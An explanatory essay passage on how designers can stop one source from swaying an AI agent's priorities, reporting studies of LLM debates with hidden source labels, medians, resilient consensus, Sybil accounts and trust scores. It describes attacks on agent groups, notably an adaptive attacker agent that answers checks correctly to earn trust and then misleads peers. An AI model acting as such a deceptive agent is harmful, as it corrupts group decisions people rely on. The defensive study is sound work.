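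But the agent can't refuse every task that favours one value over another. A refund puts kindness ahead of profit, and an order to collect a debt does the opposite. One defensible rule is that the manager may trade away what belongs to the firm, such as its profit, but not what belongs to someone else, such as the customer's chance to make an informed decision about her own table. Many cases will still be unclear, because the employee's privacy and the customer's knowledge, for example, both belong to someone other than the manager, and neither automatically takes priority.

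### Hiding the source

Soffer and colleagues found that labels can change how much weight a message gets even when they are arbitrary colours. A designer could therefore remove the labels. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in debates between language models in *When Identity Skews Debate*. Each agent answered a question, read one peer's answer and reasoning alongside its own, and answered again. The standard prompt marked which answer was the agent's own, while the anonymised prompt listed both as opinions from agents, in random order.

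The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed, and measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. In their model, an agent has a tally of support for each answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Reading the two answers adds w_peer to one tally and w_own to the other. The gap between adopting and keeping is then

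gap = [(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total

where a_peer and a_own are the tallies before the agent reads anything. The first bracket is a difference in belief and the second is a difference in how the agent treats the two sources. If both agents run on the same model, the first bracket should average zero. Without labels the second should be zero too.

With labels, agents leaned towards the peer in most cases. Choi and colleagues measured the gap between how often an agent adopted its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They tested five models on four sets of questions, and labels shifted the gap in the peer's favour in 18 of the 20 combinations. On professional medicine questions with labels, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024.

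An agent that can't tell which answer is its own can't favour either, so the two rates should match on average for any model. The fall to almost zero is therefore expected, and the main finding is the large gap with labels. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's gap went from +0.151 to −0.157 on the same questions, although nothing in the anonymised prompt indicated which answer to favour.

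A better test is whether hiding the labels blocked bad influence more than good. With the larger Qwen model on the medical questions, wrong peers talked agents out of right answers 64.3% less often, while right peers corrected wrong answers only 14.9% less often. Hiding the labels was therefore more selective than most prompts that tell a model to resist pressure, but the accuracy of the group's final vote stayed about the same across the benchmarks. Choi and colleagues prove that their model predicts this. In it, peers draw their answers from the same beliefs as the agent, so a round of debate adds no new evidence and leaves the agent's expected confidence in the right answer unchanged.

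The bias grew in a second round of debate, which is a reason to hide labels in long discussions. The evidence on larger groups is inconsistent. Choi and colleagues write in their main text that the bias can compound as peers are added, but in their comparison on the smaller Qwen model, it shrank when an agent faced four dissenting peers instead of one.

These experiments hid only whether an answer was the agent's own or a peer's. None included a manager or a friend, so using the method against a manager's influence is an extrapolation. The closest test gave agents different roles for the medical questions, including a doctor and a general assistant. Hiding the labels cut the rate at which agents adopted the doctor's answer from 52% to 35% and the assistant's from 64% to 43%, about a third in both cases. But the "doctor" was the same model with a different prompt, and both were right about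 80% of the time when answering alone, so the labels didn't reflect a real difference in expertise.

Hiding names can make an agent less accurate when one source is more reliable than another. Suppose the manager is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions on contract law, a stranger is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the manager is right 86% of the time, because the chance that she is right and the stranger is wrong (0.9 × 0.4) is six times the chance of the reverse (0.1 × 0.6). An agent that knows which answer is hers should follow it, but if the answers are unsigned and nothing else separates them, the agent can only guess.

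Names also help an agent tell who will bear the consequences and whether five messages came from one person. A designer could keep this information and hide the rest. A program outside the agent could replace the manager's name with "source A" on every message she sends, and attach her record on contract questions only when the question concerns contracts. The agent would still need her name to decide whether she may assign a task. The program would also have to remove clues from the text, such as "as your manager, I expect", that identify the sender.

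### Caps, medians and trimmed means

A designer who keeps the names can still limit how far any one source moves the result, most directly by capping w. In the running example, where the agent starts out favouring honesty by 0.2, the order reverses after many rounds if the manager gets more than 24% of the agent's attention, so a cap of 20% would prevent the reversal.

However, the agent has only three sources, so capping each at 20% leaves at least 40% of the weight unassigned. The designer must find more sources or give the remainder to the agent's anchor, which makes the agent harder for everyone to correct. A smaller starting margin requires a lower cap. With a margin of 0.05, each source would have to stay below about 7%, which requires at least 14 sources. In a group whose members pass influence on to one another, even a starting margin of 0.2 can require a cap near 6%.

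The median, the middle value when the sources' margins are sorted, avoids some of this trouble. If two colleagues favour honesty by 0.2 (+0.2 each) and the manager favours loyalty by 0.8 (−0.8), the mean is −0.13 but the median is +0.2. The manager also can't shift the median by exaggerating, since a move to −1 lowers the mean to −0.2 but leaves the median at +0.2. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

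Both methods limit how much an extreme value can shift the result, but they don't limit the number of extreme values, so they fail when enough sources repeat the same one. The table shows the result when several accounts repeat the manager's position. The trimmed mean here drops one value from each end.

| Sources favouring loyalty by 0.8 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | −0.13 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
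| 2 of 4 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 of 5 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.80 |

Once an attacker's copies make up half the sources, the median is no better than the mean. Beyond half it is worse, because the attacker fully controls the result. A designer monitoring the median would see no change until the second account arrived.

Taking medians over several values also creates a problem that averages don't have. Suppose three people weight honesty, loyalty and profit as follows:

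| | Honesty | Loyalty | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Third person | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The median margin puts honesty ahead of loyalty by 0.2, loyalty ahead of profit by 0.2, and profit ahead of honesty by 0.2, so the values form a circle and the margins don't give a ranking. Taking the median of each value's weight instead can't produce a circle, but here it ties all three values at 0.3, and those weights add up to only 0.9. A designer needs a rule for such cases, and whoever writes that rule gains some influence over the ranking.

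Engineers who design networks of sensors and robots have studied similar methods, called resilient consensus. In one standard method, the designers assume that each device has at most F faulty or hostile neighbours. At every step, each device discards up to F of the values above its own and up to F of those below, then averages the rest with its own value. If the network has enough connections and the assumption about F is right, the properly working devices converge on a value within the range of their starting values.

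With F set to 1, this method completely stops a single persistent agent from swaying the rest of the furniture maker's six agents. Each of the other five discards the −0.8 and stays at +0.2, whereas plain averaging without anchors would eventually bring them all to −0.8. The persistent agent could reverse the others' order of priorities only if at least one honest agent had already favoured loyalty. A second persistent agent would break the assumption that there is at most one. The method also needs a well-connected group. In a star network, each outer agent would discard the only message it receives whenever that message differed from its own value, and the group would stop communicating.

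All these methods treat an outlier as a likely mistake or attack. But sometimes the outlier is the only person who knows that a customer is suing the firm, or the only one the decision will hurt. If the two employees want to protect their colleague and the customer wants the truth, a median would give no weight to the customer's view. A median works best for limiting the influence a source gains just by being far from the others, combined with a separate way for a lone dissenter to present evidence that the agent can examine.

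Designers also can't apply a median directly to a conversation, because messages are text and there are no numbers to sort. Another program would have to score each message and give the agent the combined result. Scoring errors would then cause errors in the ranking, and an attacker might learn to phrase messages that the program scores incorrectly.

### Checking identity and independence

Since copies can defeat a median, a designer has to know how many different people the inputs come from. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The shop agent that accepted 164,000 votes from one person was vulnerable to a very simple version, in which the attacker didn't create the accounts.

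The usual defence is to make identities hard to acquire. The furniture maker could require staff to log in and have the mail system record the verified sender of each message in a field the sender can't edit. Between agents, a digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key sent the message. Neither method proves that the sender is right. A thief with the manager's password gets all her authority, and so does anyone who persuades the manager's AI assistant to send a message on her behalf.

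Verified people may still not be independent. If three employees forward the manager's memo, the agent has heard from four real people and learned one person's view. For factual questions, statisticians can estimate how much a group of sources is worth. If n sources are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. A hundred are worth just under two. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share errors, so adding more of them may bring little protection however carefully someone checks their identities.

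A program could trace messages to their origin and count all those from the same origin as one. If it merged the manager's three accounts in the earlier table, the median would return to +0.2. But three employees who separately notice a dangerous fault may describe it in nearly the same words, and a program that merged their messages because of the wording would weaken a strong warning. The order and timing of messages, and who had access to what, are better evidence of copying than similar phrasing.

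### Trust earned on test questions

Another option is to weight each source by its track record. Abedini and colleagues tested this on groups of language models in which one agent kept defending a wrong answer. The system's owner occasionally included questions with known answers and scored each agent on its first response, before any discussion. During the debates, each message included its sender's trust score, and the prompt told agents to treat the scores as the main factor in their decision. Agents couldn't see or change their own scores.

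The researchers compared two ways to set trust scores. In the first, agents answered ten trial questions, and each agent's score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got eight right scored 0.64. These scores did not change afterward. In the second, every agent started at 0.5, and the owner updated the scores on a random fifth of the questions, so that an attacker couldn't predict which ones counted.

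They also tested an adaptive attacker, which first earned trust by answering the trial questions correctly and then began to mislead the group. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that an attacker turned into wrong ones.

| Model | No defence | Constant attacker, random checks | Constant attacker, frozen scores | Adaptive attacker, frozen scores | Adaptive attacker, trial plus random checks |
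|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Frozen scores worked well against an attacker that was wrong from the start, cutting its success rate from 0.22 to 0.03 for Qwen3. But they were far worse than no defence against the attacker that first earned trust, whose success rate rose to 0.61. Continuing the random checks after the trial reduced that rate to 0.08.

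The scoring rule explains the failure. An attacker that answers all ten trial questions correctly scores 1, while an honest agent that makes two mistakes scores 0.64. If the attacker faces five such agents and each divides its attention among the other five in proportion to trust, the attacker's share rises from 20% to 28%. The effect on the answers was much larger than that change suggests, probably because the prompt told agents to follow the scores. An agent that follows a safeguard faithfully is exposed to the safeguard's flaws. GPT-OSS, the hardest model to mislead without a defence, became the easiest once the attacker had a high trust score.

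Abedini and colleagues conclude that continuing the checks eventually detects the attacker. The results for Qwen3 and Ministral support that, but the other three models still gave in more often than they had with no defence. Random checks alone also raised the rate at which MiniMax gave in to the constant attacker, from 0.10 to 0.16. The paper doesn't report how random checks alone performed against the adaptive attacker, so it is unclear whether those three models would do better without the trial period.

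Because the score depends on first answers, a more careful attacker could answer correctly and then argue for something else during the discussion. It could also be honest on everything except the one decision it cares about. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that the trial questions might not cover such a decision and that catching this kind of attack would need more advanced tools.

### When there is no answer key

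The larger obstacle to using trust scores for values is that the owner needs questions with known answers. The owner can check whether a tool suits a request, but can't look up whether loyalty should come before honesty in a letter about a late table. Each substitute for a known answer has a flaw.

The owner could mistakenly use people's scores for factual accuracy to decide how far to trust their judgment about values. The manager may have an excellent record on delivery dates, but that is little evidence of whether she is right to mislead a customer.

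Scoring people on how often they agree with the agent would be worse. The manager, at −0.8, would lose weight for disagreeing. If the agent's priorities were wrong, the people who could correct it would lose influence, and those who shared its mistake would gain it. Scoring people on how often they agree with the majority has the same fault, and also the problem of copies.

A panel could agree in advance on the answers to some clear cases, for example that the agent shouldn't invent a supplier to blame. Testing sources on these cases would expose anyone who approved of obvious lies. But an attacker could pass by giving the expected answers, and the test wouldn't help much with real disputes, which are mostly about cases that would divide the panel.

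Part of a value dispute can still be factual. If the manager argues that customers never care why an order is late, the agent can check past complaints, and the owner can lower the manager's score if she keeps making such false claims. The rest of the dispute is about what should matter, and the owner has to decide who may settle that part and how others can object.

That decision can limit a single source without giving anyone a numerical weight. The furniture maker could let any verified employee pause the agent, but require the owner and one other person to approve a change in its ranking after staff have had a few days to comment. A forger would then need to control two accounts and go unnoticed for several days. The delay would also hold up good corrections, but the agent could stay paused in the meantime, and a person could write the customer an honest letter.
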